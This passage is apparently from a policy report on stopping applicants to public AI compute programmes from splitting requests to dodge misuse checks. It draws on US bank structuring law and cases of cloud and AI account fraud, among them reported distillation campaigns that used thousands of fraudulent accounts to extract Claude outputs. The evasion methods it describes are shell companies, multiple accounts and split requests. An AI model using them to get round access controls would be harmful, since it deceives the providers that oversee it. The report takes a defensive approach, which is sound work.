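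A compute programme doesn't need a six-month cut-off for models trained on its own machines, because it already has the records. It should count all of an applicant's earlier models, however old, including a large model trained under one grant and used to teach a smaller one under another. According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines took the same view of such teacher models.

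An allocations officer cannot use either law to decide which requests to add together. A developer knows which model each run belongs to, but an officer starts with a name, an organisation and a number of hours. The officer therefore has to add up requests by person first, then use the application form to find out about the models.

### Designing the running total

The programme first has to decide whose hours to add. A separate total for each person is simple, but it would miss eight colleagues who each hold one Gateway grant and together exceed the 70,000-hour limit. A total for each institution would catch them, but it would also combine many unrelated projects. A university with 20 Gateway projects would have a total of 200,000 hours, nearly three times the limit, even if the teams had no connection to one another.

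The research group is the best unit for adding up projects, though its boundaries are unclear. The form could ask who heads the applicant's group. Staff would then link projects with the same head, the same supporting research grant or the same unfinished model. They shouldn't link projects just because they use the same popular open-weight model, since that would soon put most of the programme in one group. According to the University of Stuttgart, EuroHPC JU already holds research groups responsible for final reports, and a missing report may disqualify later proposals from any member of the group.

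Some people will appear on many projects for innocent reasons. A research software engineer may help a dozen teams, and ACCESS lets university support staff hold allocations so that local researchers can try out machines. A programme should link projects through their leaders and co-leaders, and keep separate totals for teaching and support accounts.

Counting only awarded hours would overstate what groups do, since many small grants go partly or wholly unused. Counting only used hours would miss the grants that a group has received but not yet spent. A combination works better:

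running total = hours used on closed grants + full size of live grants + new request

When a grant closes, its unused hours drop out. A top-up or supplement goes in as soon as the programme approves it.

How long past grants should count depends on how long a determined applicant might wait. A group that holds one Gateway grant at a time could receive at most 60,000 hours in a year, even with a top-up every time, so it would never reach a 70,000-hour limit that counted only the past 12 months. A lifetime total would avoid that problem but eventually put every productive laboratory over the limit. A 24-month window is a reasonable compromise for a group's total.

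The total for a single model should never expire, because an applicant can still build the next model from one that is two years old. Staff can calculate this total from answers to the misuse question about existing models, if the instructions make clear that applicants must name their own models too.

Staff need a common unit to add up hours from different machines. At equal utilisation, an A100-hour is worth about 0.3 H100-hours and a Frontier node-hour about 1.5. Staff should convert the hours at each machine's rate and store the result, so that later changes to credit prices don't alter old entries.

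Shared projects are the hardest to add up. If two laboratories use 10,000 hours together, the misuse total for each should include all 10,000, because either could leave with the finished model. The programme could instead split the hours equally, or by who ran the jobs, since ACCESS's records already show usage by user, but either split would understate the computing behind that model. Including the full amount in both totals counts the same hours twice, which would be wrong in a budget but does no harm when the total is used to trigger a review.

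A group that exceeds the limit should get the next tier's checks, not a refusal. Once a specialist has approved its work, the next review could wait until the group has added another 70,000 hours or changed its answers to the misuse questions. Otherwise, every small request from a busy laboratory would go back to the specialist.

The total will be too low if a group gives false names or uses another programme whose records the staff can't see.

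### One laboratory over 18 months

The record below is for an invented British speech laboratory that uses only Gateway grants. The programme applies a 70,000-hour limit over 24 months. It counts each GPU-hour on Zenith as 1.2 H100-hours, a rate that is also invented.

| Month | Entry | Change (H100-hours) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project A, led by the head of the laboratory | +10,000 | 10,000 |
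| 3 | Top-up for A | +5,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | A closes with 1,000 hours unused | −1,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 | Project B, led by a postdoctoral researcher | +10,000 | 24,000 |
| 8 | B closes with 4,000 hours unused | −4,000 | 20,000 |
| 9 | Project C on Zenith, which the head co-leads with another laboratory | +12,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | Project D, led by a research software engineer | +10,000 | 42,000 |
| 12 | C closes with 1,000 Zenith hours unused | −1,200 | 40,800 |
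| 12 | Top-up for D | +5,000 | 45,800 |
| 13 | D closes with every hour used | 0 | 45,800 |
| 14 | Project E, led by the head | +10,000 | 55,800 |
| 16 | Project F, led by the postdoctoral researcher | +10,000 | 65,800 |
| 17 | E closes with 500 hours unused | −500 | 65,300 |
| 18 | Request for project G, led by the postdoctoral researcher | +10,000 | 75,300 |

The request for project G takes the laboratory over the limit, so the request goes to a specialist. Staff could have warned the laboratory in month 16, when its total passed 80% of the limit, to give it time to prepare.

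The specialist then adds up the hours by model. Projects A, D and E trained the same speech model and used 38,500 hours between them. Project G would continue that work, bringing the total to 48,500 hours, or about 6.9 × 10²² FLOP. The other projects tested unrelated methods. Nothing here is alarming, so the specialist can approve the request well within the month that a Gateway application normally takes.

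Most of the design choices affect whether or when a review happens. Separate totals for each person would not have triggered one, because the head of the laboratory led or co-led projects that account for only 34,300 hours, and everyone else had fewer. A 12-month window would not have triggered one either. If the programme had counted half of project C towards the laboratory's total instead of all of it, the total would have been 69,900 hours, just below the limit. Counting every awarded hour, used or not, would have triggered the review two months earlier.

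Keeping such a record shouldn't take much work. The programme already has the award sizes and usage figures, so it needs only the name of the group's head and an honest answer about models. ACCESS publishes the leader, institution, title and abstract of every approved award, so even outsiders can spot some related projects.

### Requests just below a limit

Staff can also look for signs of splitting by examining the sizes of all requests together. If applicants choose sizes freely, the number of requests should change smoothly with size. A cluster of requests just below a limit, with a gap just above it, suggests that applicants are adjusting their requests to stay under it. Economists call this bunching and use it to look for public buyers who keep contracts just under the value that makes competitive bidding compulsory.

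To run the test, an analyst sorts requests into size bands of equal width and fits a smooth curve to the counts in the bands away from the limit. The curve gives the number of requests to expect in each band near the limit. The invented figures below are for a programme with a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours.

| Request size (GPU-hours) | Expected requests | Actual requests |
|---|---|---|
| 35,001 to 40,000 | 22 | 21 |
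| 40,001 to 45,000 | 19 | 20 |
| 45,001 to 50,000 | 16 | 41 |
| 50,001 to 55,000 | 14 | 6 |
| 55,001 to 60,000 | 12 | 11 |

The band just below the limit has 25 more requests than the 16 expected. If requests arrive independently, such a count typically varies by about 4 (the square root of 16), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Applicants who trimmed their plans probably account for the nine requests missing from the two bands above the limit. This can be honest, since ACCESS encourages researchers to use machines efficiently enough to fit within a tier. That leaves 16 extra requests below the limit to explain. The quick tier may have attracted new applicants, or some groups may have divided a larger need. A group that splits one request for 90,000 hours into two for 45,000 adds two requests below the limit but removes only one from far above it. To tell the difference, staff would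 check whether the extra requests come in pairs from the same groups.

The test fails where nearly everyone asks for the maximum. Gateway offers 10,000 hours and gives applicants little reason to request fewer, so requests would cluster at exactly 10,000 even if nobody had split one. Rapid Access simply offers 20,000. For either route, the analyst would have no smooth distribution of request sizes to compare with the cluster. Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem, because people who estimate they need 47,000 hours tend to request 50,000.

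On those routes, the test would work better on each group's running total of hours used, which varies much more freely than request size. If the programme announced a 70,000-hour limit, an analyst could look for groups that stopped between 65,000 and 70,000. But a programme might expect only four groups in that range by chance, and would need to find about eight to make chance an unlikely explanation. With so few groups, reading their records would be quicker than running the test.

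## What bank reporting rules teach about split requests

American banks must report large cash transactions to the government. A customer who splits a sum into smaller transactions to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money was earned legally. A compute programme can use most of the banks' method for adding up related transactions, but it should be much more careful about adopting the penalty.

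### From deposit to report

*§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to report every cash deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000. eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days after the transaction to send the report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. The bank must report even if it suspects nothing, and the customer's transaction still goes ahead.

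Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, and counts a deposit made at night or over a weekend towards the next business day.

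Under FinCEN's 1992 ruling *How should a financial institution complete a CTR*, a bank "knows" whatever any of its partners, directors, officers or employees knows, and whatever its existing systems, automated or manual, allow it to add up. In one of the ruling's examples, an internal auditor reads the previous day's cash report and notices five deposits to one account at three offices. The bank must file a report because the auditor has seen the total.

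Suppose the owner of a café deposits $4,000 in cash at her bank's Main Street branch on Monday morning and $3,500 at its station branch at lunchtime. In the afternoon, an employee deposits another $3,000 at Main Street. All three deposits go into the café's account:

$4,000 + $3,500 + $3,000 = $10,500

None of the three deposits needs a report on its own. But the two branches count as one bank, and all three deposits are made on behalf of the café on the same business day. If the bank's software totals each account's cash overnight, the bank knows about all three and must file a report.

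| Change to the example | What the bank adds together | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,500 in | Yes |
| The employee uses the night deposit box | $7,500 on Monday, $3,000 on Tuesday | No |
| The employee withdraws $3,000 instead | $7,500 in, $3,000 out | No |
| The third deposit is at a different bank | $7,500 at one bank, $3,000 at the other | No |
| The owner makes the third deposit herself, into her personal account | $10,500 in, because one person made all three | Yes |
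| A baker deposits the $3,000 for a separately incorporated bakery that she also owns | $7,500 for the café, $3,000 for the bakery | Usually no |

The bakery case follows FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are independent, unless they learn otherwise in the ordinary course of business. For example, a bank may learn that two businesses have the same employees at the same address, or that one business's account is repeatedly used to pay the other's bills. From then on, the bank adds their cash transactions together.

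### Structuring and suspicious activity reports

The café owner's reasons don't affect those totals, but they determine whether she has committed a crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction, trying to, or helping someone else do so "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

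The offence is much broader than the aggregation rule and applies to any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days. If the owner deposits $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 at another on Wednesday, neither bank has to file a cash report, but she has still broken the law if she chose those amounts and places to avoid one.

A bank that suspects structuring must file a different form, the suspicious activity report. eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires the report when the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade the rules. It also requires one when a transaction is unusual for the customer, or has no apparent lawful purpose, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it first notices the facts. It must not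 tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank and its staff from liability for filing one.

Structuring is one of the suspected crimes that banks report most often, according to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners. The manual says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank should look at the account's history before deciding whether the deposits are suspicious. Money orders are stronger evidence of structuring if they have consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, and come in groups that total just under a reporting limit.

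In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators confirmed that banks don't have to report transactions just because the amounts are close to the limit. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rules. Banks also don't have to record why they decided not to file a report. The guidance did not change the law, but a bank that had been reporting every $9,900 deposit to be safe could now stop with some confidence.

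### Ratzlaf and the change in the law

By 1993, appeals courts disagreed about whether a person had to know that structuring was illegal to be guilty of it. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). The case began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but not a cashier's cheque (one that a bank draws on its own funds). A casino employee took him to nearby banks. He learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

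Ratzlaf admitted he had done this to avoid the reports, but his defence was that he hadn't known it was illegal. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", so the Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was a crime. The Court reasoned that "willfully" would otherwise have added nothing to the requirement that he meant to evade the reports.

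The government had argued that nobody splits cash innocently. The majority disagreed, and described a small-business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks larger deposits might lead to a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court also recalled an 1862 tax of two cents on any cheque for $20 or more. Someone who owed $20 could lawfully write two cheques for $10 and pay no tax.

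After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. People already convicted filed petitions to have their convictions overturned. In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors now have to prove that defendants meant to evade the reports, but not that they knew this was a crime. The business owner in the Court's example would appear to be guilty under the new wording.

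The Treasury could have reduced the problem by making sure customers knew about the ban on structuring. In 1988 it proposed that banks tell their cash customers about the ban, but withdrew the proposal the next year.

### Complaints about the system

Structuring is a crime wherever the money came from. Prosecutors never claimed that Ratzlaf had obtained his cash illegally. A 2017 Treasury Inspector General audit examined seizures under the structuring laws and found that many involved lawfully earned money. People who earned their money lawfully can therefore lose it under a law meant mainly for drug traffickers and other launderers. A compute programme would make a similar mistake if it cancelled a laboratory's grants because their sizes looked suspicious, before asking what the laboratory was doing.

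Banks complain mostly about the number of reports they must file. Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds* describes a Senate bill of October 2025 that would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. The change would be the first overhaul of the thresholds since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banking trade groups support the bill, arguing that the present thresholds encourage banks to drop honest customers whose accounts keep producing reports. A compute programme should watch for the same effect, since busy staff might prefer groups whose requests never need a specialist.

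The reporting limit was still $10,000 in mid-September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that his department was working on higher limits that would reflect how long a bank has known a customer. A compute programme could likewise ask less of a group that a specialist has already reviewed, though this would also make it easier for a respected professor to lie.

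FinCEN has lowered the limit in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The order took effect on 3 September 2026 and expires on 1 March 2027 unless FinCEN renews it. A temporary limit would suit compute programmes too. If a developer released a genome model that seemed unusually easy to misuse, a programme could lower its limit for projects that modify that model for six months, then decide whether the lower limit was still useful.

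A fixed cash limit becomes too strict over time, while a fixed compute limit becomes too loose. Inflation pushes more ordinary transactions over $10,000, so banks file more reports of little interest. As chips and methods improve, users can build more capable models without exceeding a fixed number of GPU-hours. The cash limit has gone unchanged for decades and is now a nuisance, but a compute limit left unchanged that long would be useless.

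### Moving the rules to compute

Banks add up transactions made by or on behalf of the same person. FinCEN gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in his own account and $6,000 in his employer's on the same day. The bank must report the deposits as $11,000 because the same person made both. Combining compute requests by who submits them would be a mistake, because it would link all the teams that one research software engineer helps. Combining requests that benefit the same research group works better.

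The presumption that businesses with a common owner are separate would suit start-ups. Two companies with the same founder would have separate totals unless staff found that they shared employees or premises, or that one was training its model with the other's hours. When a bank makes a finding like this, it adds the businesses' transactions together only from that point on. A compute programme should also count earlier grants, because the companies may already have used those hours to train the model.

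The aggregation rule covers a single business day, so a customer can avoid it by waiting until the next one. Such a short window is workable partly because the ban on structuring has no time limit. Grants last for months, so a programme needs a longer window, closer to the 24-month total suggested in the previous section. It can still combine the two kinds of rule. Staff would add up recent requests automatically, and a separate ban on deliberate splitting would cover a group that waits for old grants to drop out of the total.

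A bank's duty to report depends partly on which transactions its existing systems can add together, so a bank with poor software may have less to report. Other rules limit the incentive to keep poor software, since FinCEN expects banks to have programmes designed to detect structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid reporting. A compute programme should be responsible for knowing everything in its own award and usage records, even if no one has checked them.

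The Treasury could have required customers as well as banks to file cash reports, but it required only banks to do so. Compute applicants should share the reporting duty with the programme, because the programme's records won't show everything that went into a model.

An officer who has reason to suspect splitting should tell a named misuse specialist. As in banking, a request just below a limit shouldn't be reason enough on its own. Two nearly identical proposals would be better evidence, as would a job in one project that loads a half-trained model from another.

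Two features of the bank version need changing. Thirty days is too long, because a team with 1,000 GPUs could use 720,000 GPU-hours in that time, about ten times the 70,000-hour limit in the earlier examples. The programme should pause any hours it hasn't yet released and aim to decide within a few days. Secrecy is also usually unnecessary, since the quickest way to find out why a group has two projects is to ask. Staff should keep quiet only if they suspect a crime and plan to contact the authorities. The protection for people who make reports is worth keeping, especially for a junior officer who has doubts about a famous professor.

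Most applicants who split a request should face only the checks that apply to the combined size. A harsher penalty should require proof that the applicant hid something. To keep applicants from arguing that they didn't know the rule, as the defendant did in Ratzlaf, the programme can print it on the application form, where everyone has to read it before signing.

The programme should also let people ask for less to avoid a longer check. Under FinCEN's definition, even a single transaction below $10,000 can be structuring if the customer chose the amount to avoid a report. A similar rule for compute would punish a researcher who drops one experiment and cuts her request from 72,000 hours to 69,000 so that she can start sooner. Her smaller request saves 3,000 hours, which is good for a programme that is short of computing time.

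### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank reports a transaction and lets it proceed, and investigators may read the report later. If a customer splits a deposit successfully, there is no report, so the government needs a penalty to discourage people from trying. A compute programme decides before the user gets any hours. If staff add up related requests properly, the applicant gains nothing by splitting them, and staff don't have to prove why the applicant did it unless the programme wants to punish someone.

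This makes a compute programme's job easier, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. The café owner can use her $10,500 even if the bank files a report, which she may never know about. A researcher whose projects staff have wrongly linked may have to wait for a specialist, and could eventually lose the grant. Banks can use a crude rule for adding up transactions because being flagged does almost no harm to an honest customer. A compute programme needs a better rule, or at least a quick way to correct errors.

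Cash is also interchangeable in a way that compute isn't. Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 make $11,000, wherever the customer made them. A team with 40,000 hours on Isambard-AI and 40,000 on Zenith can't simply run one job for 80,000. It would have to make its software work on two kinds of chip and move large files between Bristol and Cambridge, which a capable team could do. Adding up the hours therefore tends to overstate what a group with grants on several machines can train.

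The total for a model also needs to cover a longer period than a bank's, because a team keeps the model it has trained, whereas a customer's cash is gone once spent.

The biggest difference from banking is how often honest people make several small requests. Even in banking, the Supreme Court could think of several innocent reasons to split a deposit, and in research, separate projects are normal. A bank can check whether a transaction is unusual for the customer, but it isn't unusual for a laboratory to have five small grants. The number of requests is therefore weak evidence of splitting, and the programme has to check whether they are for the same work. It can do this more easily than a bank, since every request comes with a written description and there are few enough applicants to telephone.

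### A model clause

No programme uses the illustrative clause below, and lawyers would have to adapt it to local rules on grants and data protection.

> **Related requests**
>
> 1. Before deciding which checks apply, the programme adds your request to other requests from your research group or company over the past 24 months. It also adds all earlier hours, however old, that went into a model you will continue to train or modify.
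> 2. On the application form, you must list every request to this programme that paragraph 1 covers, including any that a colleague or partner made.
> 3. You may hold several grants for separate projects, and you may reduce a request to fit within a tier.
> 4. You must not divide one piece of work between several requests to avoid a tier's checks. You have not broken this rule if you listed all the requests on the form.
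> 5. If the programme has a reason to suspect a breach other than the number or size of your requests, it will tell you the reason and ask for an explanation. It may pause unreleased hours for up to five working days while it considers your answer.
> 6. If your requests are related, the programme will apply the checks for their combined size. It may end your grants, or refuse new ones for up to two years, only if you knowingly left out a related request or gave a false answer.
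> 7. The programme will give written reasons for any decision under paragraph 6. You may ask someone who was not involved in the decision to review it.

Paragraph 4 depends on intent, as the structuring law does, but honest applicants can protect themselves simply by being open about dividing their work. A group that does this to get a quicker first answer has done nothing wrong, because the programme can see both halves and add them up. Ratzlaf, by contrast, could stay within the law only by accepting the reports he wanted to avoid.

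Suppose the limit is 70,000 hours and two postdoctoral researchers in one laboratory request 40,000 each, for unrelated models. Each lists the other's request. Neither has broken the rules, but their combined 80,000 hours exceed the limit, so a specialist reviews the second request, confirms that the models are unrelated, and approves it.

Now suppose the two requests are for the first and second halves of one training run. The second researcher names a different group head and leaves the first request off the form. The programme could discover this when the second project loads the first one's unfinished model. It would pause the remaining hours and ask for an explanation. If the researcher had moved to a new group and misunderstood the form, the specialist would review the full 80,000 hours and the work could continue. If emails showed that the two researchers had agreed to hide the connection,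 the programme could end both grants.

The clause would do little about a group that does the first half of its training on one country's machine and the second half on another's. Paragraph 2 covers only requests to the same programme, and staff can't check an answer against records they don't hold. The aggregation rule for banks has the same gap, since each bank adds up only its own customers' cash. The structuring offence does cover transactions at several banks, but somebody still has to notice them.

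## Evidence on multiple accounts from commercial cloud services

Cloud companies have long dealt with people who obtain computing through multiple or falsely described accounts. Most known cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing repetitive calculations. The number of accounts someone used is not a reliable measure of how much computing they took. Two men each obtained millions of dollars' worth through a few accounts. A group with more than 130,000 free accounts probably obtained less computing useful for AI than one small public grant provides.

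### 130,000 free accounts

Programmers use build services to test their code automatically whenever they change it. Many of these services give away some computer time to attract users. GitHub, for example, gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month.

In October 2022 the security company Sysdig reported that an unknown group was using such accounts for mining, and named the campaign PURPLEURCHIN. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. Sysdig noticed the campaign when its scanner flagged suspicious behaviour in software the group had posted publicly.

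Three months later, Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, reported more than 40 times as many accounts. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* put the total above 130,000, including 100,723 at Heroku, and traced the group's activity back to August 2019. Sysdig's report doesn't seem to have discouraged the group, which Unit 42 calls Automated Libra, since it was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute the month after the report came out. Neither company reported an arrest.

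Morin estimated that the group would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, using computing that would cost a paying customer about $103,000. Unit 42 also found unpaid bills. One of the largest it found was $190, but the researchers suspected that others were much bigger.

For AI, this computing was worth even less. A free GitHub account came with two ordinary processor cores. Suppose all 130,000 accounts had GitHub's monthly allowance of about 33 hours, and each core could do 100 billion operations per second, which is generous:

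130,000 × 33.3 hours × 2 cores × 3,600 × 100 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is the peak figure, and at equal utilisation it is equivalent to about 880 H100-hours, less than a tenth of a Gateway grant. The cores were also spread across thousands of separate machines, which hardly matters for mining but would make training a large model almost impossible.

According to Morin, earlier abuse had led many build services to change their free offers. Some made it slower to open an account, for instance by adding CAPTCHAs, and others asked for a valid credit card. These changes delayed honest users and could exclude students who had no card. Morin also expected abuse to raise prices and slow the service for paying customers, but she didn't measure either effect.

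PURPLEURCHIN got past several of these defences. A public programme that adds a check to its smallest tier risks the same result. A determined group may need to defeat the check only once, but every honest applicant would still have to complete it.

### Parks and Ho

Charles O. Parks III, a self-styled cryptocurrency influencer from Nebraska, took computing from two cloud companies between January and August 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* values the computing at more than $3.5 million and the cryptocurrency he mined with it at nearly $1 million. He registered accounts under various names and companies, then persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service. He told one of them that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed.

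The department's announcement of the charges, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), adds that the providers let him defer payment and that he put them off when they asked about his unusual usage and growing debts. They eventually suspended some accounts. But according to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, prosecutors alleged that at one provider, where he had five accounts, he twice began using a new account within a day of a suspension for non-payment and fraud.

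One company lost $2.5 million, most of the total. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* says the two providers were probably Amazon and Microsoft, based on the indictment's descriptions. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. He had also structured his money transfers to avoid the bank reports described in the previous section.

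The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) describes a larger theft over a shorter period. Prosecutors alleged that Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, used three other people's identities to open cloud accounts between October 2017 and February 2018. He ran up more than $5 million in unpaid charges and was briefly one of the heaviest users of Amazon's cloud service. Prosecutors said that he, too, had persuaded providers to raise his limits and defer billing.

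Ho obtained almost all of that computing with one stolen identity, that of a co-founder of the company Riot Games. According to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022), he used it to buy about $5.2 million of computing from AWS and $250,000 from Google. He got $21 worth with another identity. AWS kept serving him after a bill for $1.8 million went unpaid. The victim's finance staff paid some of the charges before anyone detected the fraud, and the companies later refunded those payments. A court in Singapore sentenced Ho, who had repaid nothing, to ten years in prison for the fraud and for drug offences.

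These cases count against relying on a human decision to keep fraud out. Parks and Ho got large amounts of computing because the companies approved their requests for more, apparently without checking the explanations closely. The closest equivalent in a public programme is a top-up or an upgrade to a higher tier. Before approving one, staff should look at how the applicant used the computing hours already granted. A training website for 10,000 students has busy and quiet times of day, whereas mining runs at full capacity all night.

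Parks also wanted GPUs, the kind of chip that AI needs. According to the indictment, quoted in Vumetric's *Crypto miner arrested for skipping on $3.5 million in cloud server bills* (2024), he repeatedly asked one provider for expensive machines that had them. At $2 per GPU-hour, $3.5 million would buy 1.75 million hours, more than the largest Open Access grant. He probably got far fewer, because some of the bill was for storage and cloud companies often charge more than $2.

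### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

The recent AI cases involve companies that wanted a model's answers, rather than time on a computer, to train their own models by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

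Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns. The table shows how many accounts and exchanges the company linked to five of them. The account figures for Moonshot and Zhipu come from ten-day periods within longer campaigns.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups | Over 151 million | May to July |
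| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Zhipu averaged about 11,000 exchanges per account over ten days, while Xiaomi averaged fewer than 270 over 20 days. Ranking the campaigns by number of accounts would have put Xiaomi well ahead of Zhipu.

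These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by publication. According to Just Security, Anthropic's rival OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a US House committee, which gives the accusations some support.

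Banning accounts one at a time did little good. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together. It also requires users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who fail.

Anthropic reported in its February post that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Public programmes serve many of the same people, so they may face similar abuse. Anthropic didn't say how many of the accounts came through each route or whether they used free credits. Cloud companies have published little about abuse of their own start-up credits, so although it clearly happens, nobody outside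 these companies can say how often.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had cut the data taken by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false-positive rate was below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a million legitimate requests could produce up to 1,000 wrongful refusals.

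Some honest customers also pay for those mistakes. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer. Several developers had to rework their software to comply with the new restrictions. The claimed improvement is based on Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long it will last.

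### Signals a public programme could use

Some of the signals that exposed these accounts would be missing from a public programme, mainly because its users don't pay.

| Signal | Where it appeared | Would a public programme have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | Parks, Ho and PURPLEURCHIN | No, because the hours are free |
| Shared payment details | DeepSeek's accounts | Rarely; a shared research grant or company owner is the nearest substitute |
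| Coordinated timing | DeepSeek's accounts | Yes, in job records |
| Near-identical work | Distillation campaigns | Yes, in job records and files |
| Unusual usage for the stated purpose | Parks | Yes, and the application describes the purpose in more detail |
| New account soon after a suspension | Parks | Yes, if staff keep records of ended grants |
| Reports from other organisations | Distillation campaigns | Only if they share information with the programme |

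Unpaid bills are the most important warning sign that public computers lack. A cloud company that ignores every other warning will eventually notice that a customer owes it $1.8 million. On a public machine, a fraudulent project that stays within its grant looks like a successful one, and staff may even take its full use of hours as a good sign.

Free hours also remove one way for victims to discover fraud. Someone whose credit card pays for a stranger's computing will probably notice the charges eventually, but a professor whose name a stranger uses to get a free grant receives no bill. Programme staff can alert the professor by sending a message that says "your project has started" to an address they find on the university's website. The message costs nothing and lets her reply that she has no project.

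Timing and similar workloads are weaker evidence that accounts are linked in research than at an AI company. Laboratories run the same popular software, and half a department may submit jobs in the week before a conference deadline. False matches add up quickly because staff have to compare every pair of projects, and a programme with 800 projects has 319,600 pairs. If 1% of unrelated pairs matched on timing, staff would get about 3,200 false matches.

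Requiring a second signal with the same error rate would reduce that to about 32, few enough for staff to telephone. This assumes the two signals are independent, but honest colleagues in one department would match on several signals at once because they share deadlines, software and a network. Staff would do better to ignore these and look for something that unrelated projects rarely share, such as an unpublished dataset.

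### How few false applicants it takes

Public programmes are much better protected against mass registration than build services are. Applicants usually need an organisational email address or a university login, and a member of staff reads the application. UKRI awards a limited number of Gateway projects each fortnight, so nobody could open three a minute.

That protection matters less than it seems because public grants are so large. Four Rapid Access grants or two full Fast Lane grants exceed the 70,000-hour limit used in earlier examples, and Parks had five accounts at one provider alone.

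Shell companies look like the easier way to get multiple accounts. Parks ran his own companies, and some of his accounts used email addresses at their domains. An organisational email address, a company number and an employment contract prove very little when the applicant owns the organisation.

Anthropic's September report has a more elaborate example. It says that MiniMax set up a shell company with no visible ties to MiniMax to resell access to American models. One clue was that the reseller offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

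An allocations officer could look for similar oddities, such as a start-up with no product, customers or technical staff, but many honest start-ups also fit that description in their first few months. A 20-minute video call with the person who will run the jobs would distinguish honest applicants from fake ones better than more paperwork. An honest founder can talk about her data and code for much longer than that, while someone applying through four companies would need three other people who could take the calls convincingly.

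These cases don't show how often colleagues with genuine university logins collude. Such colleagues would have real identities and no unpaid bills, so the signals that exposed Parks and Ho would not appear. To detect them, a programme would have to rely on its own records of which projects trained the same model.

### From mining to harmful AI work

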